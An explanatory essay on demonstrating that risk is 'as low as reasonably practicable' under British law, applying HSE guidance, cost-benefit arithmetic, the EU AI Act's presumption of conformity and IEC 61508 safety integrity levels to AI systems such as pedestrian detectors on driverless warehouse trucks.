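# Demonstrating that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) for AI and other fast-changing technologies

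## What the law asks the duty holder to show

British law requires people to reduce the risks their work creates for others to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They must keep adding safety measures until the cost of any further one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. Some risk may remain, but they must be able to show that they met this test. Operators of chemical plants, railways and nuclear power stations have worked under it for decades. It also applies to newer technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI) at work, where it is harder to meet because people have little experience of how the systems fail and the methods for making them safer change from year to year.

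The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for safety at work, publishes much of the guidance on the test. It wrote the most detailed part, listed in its *Expert guidance on risk management*, for its own inspectors. They are meant to use it where the work is unusual and has no settled good practice, or where a disaster is possible.

### The rock fall at Marine Colliery

The test comes from a civil claim over a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of material fell from the side wall and killed him. The wall was very hard fireclay, with no timber supports or lining. It contained a "glassy slant", a slippery surface that does not bind to the material next to it, in this case a fossilised tree. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner, the National Coal Board, to make the roof and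 sides of every travelling road secure. The Board's only defence to a civil claim was that it had not been reasonably practicable to secure this road.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Board argued that the roadway wall had looked strong. It also argued that supporting this roadway would mean supporting every roadway in every mine, which would be far too expensive. The Court of Appeal rejected the cost argument because only the roadways that needed support had to have it, and the Board had never worked out which those were.

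In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice that the precautions would involve, "whether in money, time or trouble". If there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner has met the burden of proof. The owner must do this weighing before the accident. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk grows. HSE still treats *Edwards* as the key case and says the courts have given little other guidance on what "reasonably practicable" means.

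So the owner, not the injured worker, has the burden of proof, and must show that the cost of a precaution would have far exceeded its benefit. This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, starts from the presumption that the duty holder should implement a measure, even at a cost above its benefit, unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. HSE gives two deliberately extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

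### The 1974 Act and its vocabulary

The Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 is now the main statute. It sets out what duty holders must achieve and mostly leaves the means to them. HSE defines a duty holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk. The Act's general duties are to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. Risk specialists use the term ALARP instead. HSE holds that both terms call for the same tests, but anyone drafting legal proceedings must use the one in the legislation. Section 40 of the Act places the burden of proof on the accused in criminal cases too, so an employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

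Here, a hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase, and a risk is the likelihood of that harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place, and HSE warns its staff that it never reaches zero unless the activity stops. Some people will be harmed by risks that are ALARP. Neither an accident nor years without one therefore proves whether the duty holder complied, since the court in *Edwards* wanted to know what the owner had weighed beforehand.

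HSE expects the duty holder to assess only those hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, allowing for reasonably foreseeable events and behaviour. It also expects the assessment to consider the system as a whole rather than one hazard or location at a time.

### The test as arithmetic

For most workplace risks nobody calculates anything. The duty holder follows recognised good practice, meaning standards that HSE accepts as satisfying the law when properly applied to a relevant case. Where no such standard fits, or the stakes are high, the weighing may have to be explicit. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives it as a ratio: a duty holder may decline a measure if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than a "disproportion factor". Put the other way round, the duty holder must adopt the measure unless

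C > D × R × V

where C is the cost of the measure, R is the risk it removes (the fall in the yearly probability of the accident, times the number of years), V is the money value of the harm the accident would do, and D is the disproportion factor.

HSE's example is a chemical plant with a lifetime of 25 years and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At HSE's 2003 values, which run from £1,336,800 for a death down to £300 for a slight injury, the harm comes to about £37.1 million. Eliminating the risk is then worth £9,283 over the life of the plant. HSE thinks a factor above 10 unlikely even for consequences this severe, and with a factor of 10 the most the company would have to spend is

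10 × (0.00001 × 25) × £37,134,000 ≈ £93,000.

This ceiling is low for an accident that kills 20 people because the estimated probability is low. No one could check that estimate by watching a single plant. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, the ceiling would be £930,000.

HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the cost of a measure exceeds the limit by less than that factor, this is not convincing evidence that the measure is unreasonable, unless the duty holder has already used the cautious end of the range. Doubt about the inputs therefore counts against refusing the measure. The duty holder may count the costs of installation, training, maintenance and unavoidable lost production, but must subtract any savings the measure brings and leave out deluxe versions of it. The company's ability to afford the measure is irrelevant, because HSE wants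 the same standard for rich and poor firms. If several options pass the test, the duty holder must choose the option or combination that leaves the lowest residual risk, even if a less protective one is much cheaper.

HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis on its own is not an ALARP case, and that no one can use it to argue against a statutory duty or to justify evidently poor engineering.

### How large is "gross"?

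HSE prescribes no single number for D. In HSE principles for cost-benefit analysis, it says that it has no algorithm for deciding when disproportion becomes gross and that this must be judged case by case. Its rules of thumb, which its nuclear specialists took from HSE's submission to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, are a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE also thinks the factor should reflect the number of people who could die at once, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each.

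In the chemical plant example, moving from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10 raises the ceiling from under £19,000 to £93,000, yet nobody has fixed which factor applies. That vagueness has practical effects. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and that operators who ask for clarity are sometimes told that only a court can settle the point. It suggests that over-compliance may be a rational response.

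Some lawyers doubt that the disproportion has to be gross. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011) a Supreme Court justice called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, sets that remark beside a recommendation from the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce to ask only what is proportionate. Nail's firm had proposed substantively the same test to the taskforce, so the article is partly advocacy. The UK government responded in March 2026 with a plan to define the term in legislation for employers in the nuclear industry. It intended to consult in the summer and finish by the end of the year, without lowering protection for workers or the public. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had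 progressed significantly. A duty holder preparing a case now should still expect to meet the gross disproportion test.

### Three regions of risk

The permissible disproportion grows with the risk, so the initial size of the risk matters. HSE (1988) first published a framework for sorting risks by size after the Sizewell B inquiry report recommended one for nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) contains the general version, and the figures below are its guidelines for a person's annual risk of death.

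| Region | Workers | Members of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | More than 1 in 1,000 | More than 1 in 10,000 | The activity cannot go on, whatever its benefits, unless the duty holder brings the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The duty holder reduces the risk until it is ALARP, and reviews it periodically |
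| Broadly acceptable | Less than 1 in a million | Less than 1 in a million | HSE does not usually press for more, but the duty remains |

HSE does not intend these figures as rigid benchmarks, and it admits that the upper limits rarely constrain duty holders in practice. Even in construction, the rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 death for every 21,000 workers. Public concern about a hazard often matters more than the level of individual risk in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable.

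The duty still applies to risks in the bottom row. It comes from the Act, which contains no threshold below which a risk stops counting, while the boundaries are HSE's policy for its own decisions. HSE accordingly says that duty holders must reduce even these risks wherever it is reasonably practicable to do so. This can matter in practice, because risks that are trivial for each person add up when many people bear them. At a site with 1,000 workers, each facing a risk of exactly 1 in a million a year, eliminating that risk over 25 years is worth about £33,000 at the 2003 value for a death, and a factor of 2 doubles the sum. A measure that eliminated the risk for £20,000 would therefore still be required.

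This may change for nuclear sites. The UK government asked an expert panel to consider whether risks at or below the broadly acceptable level should count as ALARP unless there are compelling reasons otherwise. The panel's remit did not cover HSE's framework or its boundaries for other industries.

### AI at work

HSE has not made a separate test for AI. Its published position is that the 1974 Act applies to any technology because it sets objectives without prescribing how to reach them. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must carry out a risk assessment and put controls in place, including against cyber attack, to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Minutes of an HSE (2026) board meeting in January likewise record that the existing framework already requires duty holders to identify and manage the risks that AI brings into their workplaces.

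HSE's remit covers AI in the workplaces it polices and in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for work. It hopes that, as benchmarks develop, AI risk will stop being novel and employers will manage it like any other risk. It has promised new guidance for 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI, a commitment that was not in the HSE version of December 2025. Until that guidance exists, an employer with a new kind of system can follow the approach HSE describes for any new technology without relevant good practice. The employer follows existing good practice as far as it goes, asks what more could be done, and then either does it or goes back to comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

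That comparison needs a value for R, the risk that the measure removes. Suppose the chemical plant's owner is considering a measure that costs £40,000. With a factor of 10, the owner must adopt it if it removes more than about 43 per cent of the explosion risk and may decline it if it removes less. Engineers can estimate R for a relief valve from failure records. For a new way of testing an AI controller, the estimate might range from 10 to 90 per cent, so the most the owner could be required to spend might be between £9,300 and £84,000. By the time someone has narrowed that range, a better method may be available. The comparison therefore leaves open what a duty holder must show when nobody knows how much risk a measure removes and the available measures keep changing.

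## Whether following a fixed list of measures can be enough

An inspector judging whether a company has reduced its risks enough usually starts with good practice rather than the cost-benefit ratio. Many recognised standards contain a fixed list of measures, written in advance so that anyone can check compliance. If following the list were always enough, the company would never have to estimate how much risk a measure removes.

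### What counts as good practice

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) sets out for inspectors several sources of good practice. Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that an employer did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the employer at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Following the code is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters it covers. Other sources include HSE's own guidance, guidance from government departments and trade bodies, and standards from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Even an unwritten practice can count if an industry has settled on it and can describe it clearly. "Best practice", by contrast, usually means a standard above the legal minimum.

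HSE recognises a practice only if its writers have taken account of the risks to individuals and to society, the sacrifice and the benefits, whether the measures are technically feasible and "the level of risk control they achieve". The practice should rely as much as possible on removing hazards and on physical engineering controls, and as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. It must also define its scope and when it is relevant.

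Under these conditions, a list can replace the weighing that the court asked for in *Edwards* because the people who wrote the list have already done that weighing. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers major hazards such as chemical plants, states that where good practice fully meets the ALARP requirement, the duty holder need not take explicit account of costs, feasibility and remaining risk, although the legal duty to do so remains. The duty holder must still show that the practice is relevant and up to date.

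The condition about the level of control is the hard one for an AI standard to meet. A committee can define the standard's scope without any testing, but it cannot know how much control the measures achieve unless somebody has measured it.

### When compliance is enough, and the five steps when it is not

HSE says that compliance with good practice alone may be enough to demonstrate ALARP, and gives recognised standards for the makers of work equipment as an example. In *Experiences in ALARP Demonstration* (2018), Rushton and Finch, consultants who help companies write these demonstrations, describe a short version for such cases, in which the duty holder claims to be following relevant good practice that fully covers the activity. Their longest version adds a review of what the good practice covers, a search for further measures and a justification for each one the company rejects.

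A company needs the longer version when the risk is high or the situation complex. HSE's example is an activity that could harm many people in a single event and that the good practice does not fully cover. In high-consequence cases it also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is improbable. It sets duty holders five steps:

1. Review the accident scenarios and the arrangements for preventing, controlling and mitigating them.
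2. Identify the relevant good practice.
3. Comply with it as far as it applies.
4. Ask whether any other measures would be effective in further reducing the risks.
5. Work out which of those measures are reasonably practicable, and adopt them.

The fourth step is the important one here, because a company can't complete it just by following a list. Suppose a warehouse company runs driverless trucks in a yard where people also walk. Each truck detects pedestrians with a learned component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data (here, pictures) rather than from written rules. The company follows a standard for such detectors and then reaches step four. It could reduce the risk with a fence between the walkway and the truck lanes, a lower speed limit, or a timetable that keeps people out of the yard while the trucks run. A standard for detectors might include none of these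 measures, yet the fence would protect people even when the detector missed them.

HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, which deals with design, favours this kind of solution because it ranks eliminating a hazard above controlling it. It also recommends that designers start from the safest practicable option and move to the next safest only if they can show that the first is not reasonably practicable. A company that starts from a list of detector measures and works up towards safer options may never consider the fence.

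### The argument that the list is enough

The claim that a duty holder can stop at the end of the list depends on four premises:

1. The list covers every hazard that the duty holder ought to deal with.
2. The measures on it work, reducing the risk by about as much as its writers supposed.
3. Nothing better is reasonably practicable. In the notation of the previous section, C > D × R × V for every measure that is not on the list.
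4. All of this is still true today.

If all four are true, the duty holder has met the legal duty. How plausible they are depends on the technology. They are very plausible for a pressure vessel and very implausible for the pedestrian detector.

**Coverage of the hazards.** Engineers have built pressure vessels, which are closed containers for gas or liquid under pressure, since the age of steam. The vessels burst for a fairly small number of reasons, such as excess pressure, corrosion, cracks from repeated loading, brittle steel and bad welds. A modern design code deals with each of these, but it does not deal with everything around the vessel, such as whether a company should put a well-made tank of chlorine next to a school. HSE warns that joining separate systems together can increase the risk, and it tells its major-hazards inspectors that most guidance for onshore industries does not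 adequately cover risks to the public.

Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a pedestrian detector can fail. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of research on finding dangerous driving situations, calls it "practically impossible" to identify all the weaknesses of an automated driving system and all the conditions that trigger them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of a detector trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing, which might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. It also describes a real crash in which a robotaxi's software tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. A list written before that crash could easily have included buses but missed this way of failing to track one.

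Testing before release may not solve the problem. Koopman and Widen point out that the hazards may be heavy-tailed, meaning that much of the risk comes from a very large number of situations that are each rare. Suppose a truck meets a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours on average, and that all such situations are equally harmful. If there are only 10 kinds, each arising once in 10,000 hours, the developer will see each kind about ten times in 100,000 hours of testing and can put nearly all of them on the list. If there are 10,000 kinds, each arising once in 10 million hours, the developer will see only about 100 of them in the same testing, and fixing all 100 would remove only 1 per cent of the risk.

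For a pressure vessel, engineers can largely calculate whether the safety measures will work. The stress in the wall of a thin-walled cylinder is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness. At 1 megapascal, about ten times atmospheric pressure, a vessel with a radius of 1 metre and a wall 10 millimetres thick carries a stress of about 100 megapascals. Doubling the thickness halves the stress. The manufacturer can then test the vessel by filling it with water and raising the pressure above its working level.

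A developer has no such formula for calculating how many fewer people a detector will miss after training on another 5,000 pictures of yellow jackets. Tests on stored pictures provide some evidence, but the yard may differ from the pictures. People may also change their behavior in response to the measure. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, considers adding a brake light in the rear window of a car. There is good reason to expect the light to help, since drivers can see through the car in front to the one beyond it. But any figure for the reduction in risk is guesswork until there are enough accident records for cars with and without the light. Drivers might also follow more closely and cancel the benefit, just as workers might take less care around trucks that they expect to stop.

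**Whether anything better is practicable.** A vessel code draws on a long record of failures and attempts to prevent them, so an engineer who follows it is unlikely to find a cheap and effective measure that everyone else has missed. Searching for one also costs money. Rushton and Finch say that where good practice covers the full scope of an activity, looking for further measures may itself be disproportionate. This does not carry over to the detector, for which the fence is still available. HSE also accepts that for some designs several practices may be in use, and that people may disagree about which counts as good practice. Developers keep producing new ways to train, test and monitor learned components, and the committee behind a standard can consider only those that existed when it was writing.

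A fixed list of measures can go out of date. According to HSE, good practice can change when technology improves the control of a risk, a measure becomes cheaper, people learn more about the hazard, or they no longer accept the level of risk that the old practice left. For pressure vessels these changes are mostly slow, though Rushton and Finch find that owners of old chemical plants can struggle to show that new technology and prices do not justify new measures. For the detector, such changes can happen within months. The developer may also retrain the detector, and last year's test results would then describe different software. In either case, HSE treats reviewing risks and possible measures as a continuing duty.

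A vessel manufacturer working within the code's scope can therefore often rely on it. The warehouse company cannot rely on a detector standard in the same way, even if it follows every line, because all four premises are doubtful.

### The case for lists

Lists nevertheless have advantages over case-by-case judgement. They are predictable, so a company can work out what compliance will cost before it commits to a design. This partly answers the complaint, reported by Hazards Forum, that inspectors are inconsistent. Lists are also easier to audit. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a relief valve is in place, whereas checking an estimate of how often the vessel would burst without it takes a specialist, and two specialists may disagree. HSE says it uses good practice partly to make its inspectors' assessments consistent and cost-effective.

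A list also reflects more than a single company's opinion. Rushton and Finch quote HSE, which describes good practice as the product of discussion with stakeholders "to achieve a consensus about what is ALARP". A company that decides for itself what is ALARP doesn't need anyone else's agreement, and it usually has a financial interest in the result.

Miller explains why that interest is dangerous. Calculating the risk of a rare accident takes so many assumptions that analysts can accept any number that feels right or suits their purpose, since they have no incentive to disbelieve it and no practical way to check it. Even a huge error can go unnoticed for years. Miller says this happened with the expert evidence against Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of murdering her two sons, which was wrong by nine orders of magnitude. A company that has to follow a list cannot use a convenient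 probability to justify skipping a measure. But Miller recommends a reasoned argument for each case, without predicted probabilities, so this criticism supports avoiding such numbers more than it supports using lists.

Lists also leave room for self-serving judgement. Koopman and Widen observe that people who care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to read a standard's definitions in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. The warehouse company could decide that its yard is within the scope of a standard written for quieter yards, or that a weak test satisfies a clause requiring "sufficient" testing.

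A fixed list keeps most of its advantages if it is treated as a minimum. An inspector can still check quickly whether a company meets it, and the company still cannot use a favourable estimate to justify less protection. HSE treats relevant good practice this way and does not normally accept a lower standard of protection. A duty holder may take a different approach, but must show that the risks are no greater than good practice would have achieved.

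A list used as a floor also has to meet a much lower standard. Its measures must be worth adopting, but it does not have to cover every hazard or contain the best measure available. It can therefore be useful for the detector years before anyone could defend it as complete. But a listed measure may still do little, in which case companies will waste money on it. A company that wants to replace it with something better must show that the alternative is at least as safe, which requires the estimates that the list was supposed to avoid.

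A minimum set of measures doesn't settle when the duty holder can stop adding more. Under HSE's practical rule for its major-hazards inspectors, risks are ALARP if neither the inspector nor the operator can identify any further measure that looks reasonable at first sight. This rule makes sense for a chemical plant, where both sides know the options well, but it is less reliable for a new kind of detector, where the developer may know far more than the inspector and has a reason not to suggest expensive measures.

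### Too strict and too lax

Going beyond the list means applying the ALARP test directly, and Koopman and Widen doubt that the test suits novel or immature technology. In a short comment on a Ministry of Defence standard, they write that ALARP might be seen as too rigorous, too lax or both. They say it is in some ways more rigorous than the usual test for road vehicles, the absence of unreasonable risk, because the developer must keep reducing the risk where practicable even after it is no longer unreasonable. But there may be no practicable way to reduce a new technology's risk to a level that the people affected would accept, and the developer could then pass the ALARP test with a system that is still too dangerous.

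Both complaints could apply to the same truck. Suppose a supplier offers the warehouse company a new monitoring method whose effect on the risk is largely unknown. Where uncertainty is large, HSE expects operators of major hazards to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight, and to adopt new technology unless they can demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally". If inspectors treated the yard the same way, the company might have to buy several such methods and later find that most of them did little. Even then, a worker in the yard might still face a 1 in 2,000 chance of death each year, and that risk would be ALARP if nobody could suggest another practicable measure.

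The objection that the law is too strict is the easier one to answer. The company may still refuse a measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate on any plausible estimate of its effect. If it thinks its measures do not work, it can spend the money on evidence instead. The law puts the burden of uncertainty on the company that creates the risk, which is better than leaving it with the people exposed to that risk.

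One reply to the charge of laxity is that HSE expects a new facility not to create more risk than the best existing practice for comparable functions. This is more demanding than HSE's upper limit on tolerable risk for workers, which allows a risk of 1 in 2,000. If the best yards with human drivers expose their workers to a risk of 1 in 50,000, the driverless yard fails by a wide margin. Another reply is that the company can limit how it uses the trucks, by keeping a human supervisor in each one or by waiting a year for a better detector. These are safety measures too, and their cost is mainly lost production. So it will seldom be literally true that no practicable measure exists, although the company may still argue that waiting costs too much.

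I think these replies meet most, but not all, of the objection for workplaces. Comparing driverless vehicles with human drivers requires a fair baseline, which Koopman and Widen say is difficult to establish. They also care about who bears the risk, and they expect some of the people affected to reject a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. HSE considers the most exposed individuals separately from society as a whole, and it subtracts from a measure's benefit any risk the measure transfers to other people. That does not settle whether pedestrians should have to accept the trade-off. Koopman and Widen would define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which reducing total risk is only one. A duty holder could adopt such constraints in addition to ALARP.

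### The presumption of conformity in EU law

EU product law gives lists a larger role than British law does. According to the European Ombudsman, the New Approach policy has since 1985 restricted legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the request of the European Commission. If a product complies with a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to public authorities.

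In Britain the duty holder must prove that it reduced risk as far as was reasonably practicable. For a pressure vessel, who has the burden of proof may make little difference, because the evidence is good. For a detector whose safety measures have unknown effects, whoever has the burden will probably lose, so British law favours the injured person and the EU presumption of conformity favours the manufacturer.

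Both systems once applied in British factories. In guidance from 2003, when the UK was an EU member, HSE told its inspectors that the essential requirements effectively set "a maximum enforceable standard" for the equipment they covered, whereas elsewhere HSE treated required measures as a minimum. Inspectors could ask for more only if the equipment was being used outside the scope of the requirements, or if the requirements no longer represented the state of the art. In the second case, they had to follow a formal procedure to inform the Commission.

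The EU's AI Act uses the same model for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission, the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Some product laws also let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside assessor, if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they may do this for a product with high-risk AI only if they have also applied harmonised standards or official specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

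The Act's test for reducing risk is different from ALARP. The current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks and eliminate or reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible". The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The Commission's original proposal said "as far as possible", which *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* calls an exacting standard that leaves no room for considering cost. The current wording does not mention cost or gross disproportion either, although it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it could require a feasible design change that would be too expensive to be required under ALARP. But how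 strict the test is depends heavily on who judges the remaining risk acceptable, and by what standard.

Article 9 also requires a continuous process, reviewed regularly throughout the system's life, so a provider cannot satisfy it by completing a list once. Article 9 does not apply to every AI system that could kill someone. A pedestrian detector in a road car, for example, comes under a group of product laws that includes those on vehicles and aviation. The Future of Life Institute's text shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to systems under these laws. For some other products, the Commission may limit the provider's duties under Article 9 where the product law already protects people at least as well.

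None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an amending regulation moved it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason, given in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), was that delays to the standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

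The effort to speed up AI standards has weakened the argument that lists rest on consensus. CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation is positive (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The drafters will address comments from that consultation in the next version of the standard, after the first is in use. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that several members of the technical committee warned that the accelerated process, which also included a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus.

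Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the standard on quality management as published in 2026 and the one on risk management as still in development. The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for consultation in May. It sets out a process for identifying hazards, estimating risks, controlling them and monitoring whether the controls work. Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the Commission cites a final version similar to the draft, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity by following the process and applying a limit it had set itself.

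## How software safety standards choose measures

Safety standards for ordinary software, in which programmers write every rule, are much older than those for AI. The committees that write them must also choose measures without knowing how much risk each one removes. Most of these standards grade software by how its developers built and checked it. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions in any industry, and other committees use it as the starting point for industry-specific standards.

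### Why the standards grade the way software is built

Valves corrode and relays wear out at rates that engineers can estimate from failure records. Software, which does not wear out, fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or data, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers call this a systematic failure. Every copy of the program has the same mistake, whether it runs at another plant or as a backup.

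Successful tests also provide less information about software than about a pressure vessel. A vessel that holds at 20 times atmospheric pressure will hold at 19 times. A program that responds correctly to readings of 100 and 102 may still fail at 101, because a tiny change in the input can send it down a different branch of the code. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group on nuclear safety, gives this discontinuity as the main difference between computers and conventional equipment.

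Very low failure rates also take too long to demonstrate by testing. According to *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per hour. The target for the most critical aircraft software is 1 in a billion per flying hour. The paper cites an estimate that testing one copy of the software to this level would take 114,155 years (a billion hours). A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 114 years.

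Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, traces safety integrity levels (SILs) back to HSE's guidelines on programmable electronic systems. At the time, software mistakes were not thought to be a matter of probability, so HSE used a "level of safety integrity" in place of a failure rate. IEC 61508 later attached failure rates to the levels anyway. A SIL now determines both how often a safety function may fail and which methods developers should use for the software.

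### From a hazard to a SIL

A company that follows IEC 61508 does not start with the software. It works through these steps:

1. Identify the hazards of the whole system, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be.
2. Decide how far the risk must fall, and which safety functions will reduce it.
3. Turn each function's share of the reduction into a target failure rate, and read off the SIL.
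4. Allocate the requirements to hardware and software, and select development techniques for that SIL.

Take the chemical plant from the first section, and suppose that its owner is still designing it and wants the chance of an explosion to be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The pressure in the reactor would run out of control about once every 50 years, and the reactor would explode each time unless a shutdown function closed the feed valve. If p is the probability that the shutdown function fails when needed, then

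0.02 × p = 0.00001, so p = 0.0005.

The function may fail at most once in 2,000 demands. The owner then looks up this number in the table of SILs. The table here lists the bands as given by LDRA, a maker of software testing tools.

| SIL | Function needed only occasionally: average probability of failure when needed | Function needed often or all the time: probability of a dangerous failure per hour |
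|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The shutdown function therefore needs SIL 3. IEC 61508 does not allow a target failure rate below the lower limits for SIL 4 for any single system.

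Engineers can calculate how often the pressure sensor and the valve will fail at random, but not how often the program that connects them will fail. In the introduction to the second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the committee accepts that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures, and says that its rules for avoiding and controlling them come from industrial experience and judgement. The standard nevertheless lets a developer who has met all its requirements claim that a function has achieved its target failure rate.

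### The technique tables

Those requirements include the technique tables. Each table covers one stage of the work, such as specification, architecture or testing, and grades every technique for each SIL. The entries below come from IEC's late draft of the first edition (1997), and the second edition may differ in places. HR stands for highly recommended, R for recommended and NR for not recommended. A dash means the committee makes no recommendation either way.

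| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal methods for specifying requirements | R | R | HR | HR |
| Formal methods for specifying requirements | – | R | R | HR |
| Fault detection and diagnosis | – | R | HR | HR |
| Graceful degradation | R | R | HR | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for correcting faults | – | NR | NR | NR |
| Language subset | – | – | HR | HR |
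| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Probabilistic testing | – | R | R | HR |

Semi-formal methods use structured notations, such as truth tables and diagrams of a program's states, while formal methods use mathematical logic. Graceful degradation means dropping less important functions to keep the critical ones running. A language subset is a programming language without its most error-prone features. In static analysis, developers examine the code without running it. In probabilistic testing, they run it on a large sample of realistic inputs to estimate how often it fails.

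The grades differ in how much a developer must explain. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique, or uses one that the committee advises against, should write down the reason during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. A developer who omits a technique that is only recommended doesn't have to explain why. Some entries, such as the two kinds of specification method in the table, are alternatives, and the developer need satisfy only one of them. The committee also warns readers of one table not to assume that an unlisted technique is forbidden.

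Suppose the developer of the shutdown function specifies it with state diagrams, writes it in a language subset, includes fault detection, runs static analysis and decides against graceful degradation. Only the last choice needs a reason. The developer can justify it because the function has a single task, so there is nothing less important to drop, and the function closes the valve if it detects a fault in itself.

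The developer can also skip probabilistic testing without giving a reason, because the standard only recommends it at SIL 3. Yet this technique comes closest to measuring what the SIL specifies. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails less than once in 2,000 demands, a tester needs about 6,000 simulated demands without a failure. That may well be feasible for a shutdown function, if the simulated demands resemble real ones.

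The record also has to show how thoroughly the developer applied each technique and who checked the work. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors, reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard's second edition. Testers may rely on their own judgement at SIL 1 or 2, but at SIL 3 the developer should, where possible, use objective acceptance criteria, such as how much of the code the tests cover. An independent colleague can assess software at SIL 1, while at SIL 3 the assessor should come from a separate department or, in some cases, a separate organisation. The association's assessment template (The 61508 Association, 2023) has a row for each requirement, with space for the supporting documents and the assessor's comments.

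### What the standard contains on ALARP

The second edition covers ALARP in an annex to Part 5, among several example methods for choosing a SIL. The annex is informative, so a company can comply without using it. IEC does not prescribe how to determine the SIL, and it describes these annexes as simplified illustrations.

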